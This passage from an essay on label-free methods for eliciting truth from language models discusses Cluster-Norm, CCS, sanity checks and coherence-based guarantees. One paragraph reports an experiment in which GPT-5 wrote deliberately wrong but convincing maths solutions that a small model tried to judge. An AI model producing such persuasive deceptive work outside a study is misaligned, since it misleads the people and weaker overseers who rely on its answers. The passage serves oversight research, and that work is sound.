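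Canavan and colleagues later tried Cluster-Norm on the maths problems that mention a professor, and it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. They do not explain why, but the method can remove a feature only if the averaged activations form separate clusters according to that feature. Such clusters form easily when every text contains one of two words. But the professor's answer is a different number in each problem, and the distracting feature is whether that number matches the first solution or the second. Two problems in which the professor favours the first solution may have nothing else in common, so the method is unlikely to put them in the same cluster. Political statements may be difficult for a similar reason if they cluster by topic, such as taxes or guns, rather than by leaning.

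If every claim in a cluster is true, Cluster-Norm removes the difference between true and false along with the distraction, because it subtracts the averages within the cluster. The clusters could contain as few as five pairs. If claims are equally likely to be true or false and fall into clusters at random, one in sixteen clusters of five will contain only true claims or only false ones. The share would be higher if the program grouped related misconceptions.

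Cluster-Norm doesn't require anyone to name the distracting feature first, so it can exclude rivals that no researcher has thought of, much as Bridges's comparison of fruit flies ruled out a whole class of causes. But the class Cluster-Norm excludes is narrow, and removing rivals only helps truth move up the ranking. When Laurito and colleagues varied the prompt, Cluster-Norm changed the accuracy of CCS by at most one percentage point, because there was no distracting feature to remove.

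### Checks on the winner

Farquhar and colleagues propose sanity-checking any new method by running it on modified prompts and comparing its answers with features that are not knowledge, as well as with the correct answers. Both comparisons are necessary because a probe that classifies 50% of film reviews correctly might be guessing or might be detecting the word "Banana" perfectly.

They took other useful precautions. They trained each method from many random starting points, which revealed differences between CCS probes that an average would have hidden. They also compared each method with a probe with random weights and a probe trained on labels. In the test where Alice gives wrong answers about companies, they used only the other topics to decide which of a probe's outputs meant "true". Using the company texts might have led them to reverse a probe that was nearly always wrong about companies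 and conclude that it was nearly always right.

These checks help decide whether to believe the winner, without changing the lot or the ranking. Suppose someone assigns a 0.3 chance that a probe tracks truth, a 0.5 chance that it tracks a rival on the list of checks, and a 0.2 chance that it tracks an unlisted rival. If the probe passes every check, and the checks would have caught every listed rival, the chance that it tracks truth rises to 0.6 (0.3 ÷ 0.5). The chance that it tracks an unlisted rival also rises, to 0.4, and further checks for the listed rivals will not reduce it.

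One could also make the ranking stricter by adding more logical rules to the loss. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to exclude trivial features such as "Banana", but not a model's representations of other people's beliefs, since those beliefs can obey the same rules. Favouring truth would therefore require something besides logic, most obviously what the model has already learned about the world.

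### Coherence as a short description

Qiu and colleagues analyse methods that rely on this knowledge. Their objective, coherence, is the logarithm of the joint probability of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, which can be written as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Here the model sees only the earlier answers when it predicts each one, while ICM shows it all the others.

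They illustrate coherence with two questions, about which sauce to use on burgers and which to use on fries. A model assigns a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both, and 0.175 to mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. The first pair has a coherence of −1.74 and the second −2.51, so mayonnaise on both is more coherent. But taken separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, at 0.35 to 0.3, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. So even if these probabilities are correct, the most coherent answers are not always the most accurate. Choosing mayonnaise for both gives a better chance of getting both answers right, but choosing mustard and ketchup gets more answers right on average.

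A code can represent a message of probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits, so the most coherent set of answers has the shortest description in a code based on the model's probabilities. Mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits, and the other pair takes 2.51. Statisticians often penalise long descriptions to avoid overfitting, because many sets of answers will fit a few labelled examples and most of them will be wrong about everything else.

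Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for someone who chooses answers by balancing their fit to *N* labelled examples against the length of their description. Let *B* be the number of bits needed to describe all the correct answers. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen answers is at least

1 − √((4*B* + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) ÷ *N*).

With 10,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80% if the correct answers take 100 bits, but only about 37% if they take 1,000. So the guarantee is useful only if the correct answers are already fairly predictable under the model.

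Qiu and colleagues' main theorem, mentioned earlier, is that the guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the correct answers. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits that come from using the wrong probabilities. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best approximation available because it has learned from the largest sample of data.

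They note that the theorem concerns a lower limit on accuracy in the worst cases, and that a method with the best guarantee may still do worse than others in typical cases. They have not directly compared this penalty with other kinds.

The guarantee requires labels, which is a more serious limitation for label-free methods. The proof assumes that the labelled examples are a random sample of all the questions, so it does not apply if people can label only the easy ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model's original training can replace the labels. They conjecture that maximising coherence alone then gives nearly the same result, provided the number of unlabelled questions suits the amount of relevant training data. Their argument for this is heuristic, and they warn that too many unlabelled questions on a niche subject could greatly reduce accuracy.

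In one experiment, a program repeatedly replaced a small Llama model's answers to 100 maths problems with new ones, generated while the model could see its answers to other problems. In the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. But accuracy typically peaked about halfway through each run, at an average of 45.9%. Some of the difference between peak and final accuracy is luck, since picking the best of 40 rounds favours lucky ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early to avoid optimising coherence too far, but choosing the right moment requires some way to measure accuracy.

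### Privilege in a language model

The theorem's condition resembles what van Fraassen called privilege, the supposed human gift for thinking of the right hypotheses. Coherence leads to the truth only if the model's training has already put true answers in the lot by making them probable.

A model's privilege is easier to test than an inborn human gift, because researchers can measure how many bits the model needs to describe answers they know to be correct. There is also good reason to expect models to have some privilege, because much of their training text records things that people have checked. This gives them a lot of the background knowledge that Psillos thought scientists could rely on.

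But a pretrained model approximates the process that generates text, while the theorem needs a model that approximates the process that generates correct answers. These processes are close on subjects that people understand well, but they may differ on questions that people cannot check. For a model trained only on text written before 1860, the existence of Vulcan would fit well with Newton's theory, the discovery of Neptune and Leverrier's reputation. The correct explanation of Mercury's orbit would take a very long description, because nobody had written down anything like it.

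Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that coherence might favour a consistent set of false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that such beliefs usually contradict what the model learned in training, though they leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. This answer works well for conspiracy theories, which a lot of text contradicts, but less well for Vulcan, which the best science of the time supported. They add that mistaken ideologies have usually failed because they conflicted with new observations. The Vulcan hypothesis failed this way too, but astronomers had to use telescopes to make those observations.

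One of their experiments comes closer to testing questions that a judge cannot check. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to advanced maths problems, along with deliberately wrong but convincing ones, and a very small model judged them. When the small model saw the solutions one at a time, it found the deceptive ones more probable. But when it saw related solutions together, in groups of about five, the honest groups gained more in probability than the deceptive ones. Coherence therefore gave the small model information about truth that it could not get from single solutions. However, GPT-5 produced these errors on request, and they may have had little in common, whereas the errors of a mistaken theory can support one another, as the Newtonian arguments for Vulcan did.

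Better evidence would come from questions whose answers exist but were unavailable to the model and its users. Researchers could test a model on questions that scientists settled after its training data ends. They could also use questions that only specialists can answer, and compare the model's choices with the specialists' only at the end. The blog posts that ICM classified better than human annotators are a simple example, because the bloggers' sex was on record but the annotators could not reliably guess it.

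It would help to arrange such questions by difficulty and measure how many bits the model needs for each correct answer. If the number stayed low from school questions through specialist ones to recently settled ones, that would be a reason to trust the model on slightly harder questions. If it rose steadily, the right answers would probably soon be out of reach. Like Dellsén's estimates of how often scientists miss a rival hypothesis, these results would be a guide only to similar questions. They would support trusting a model much more on a question that known ideas can answer than on one that needs a theory nobody has written down.
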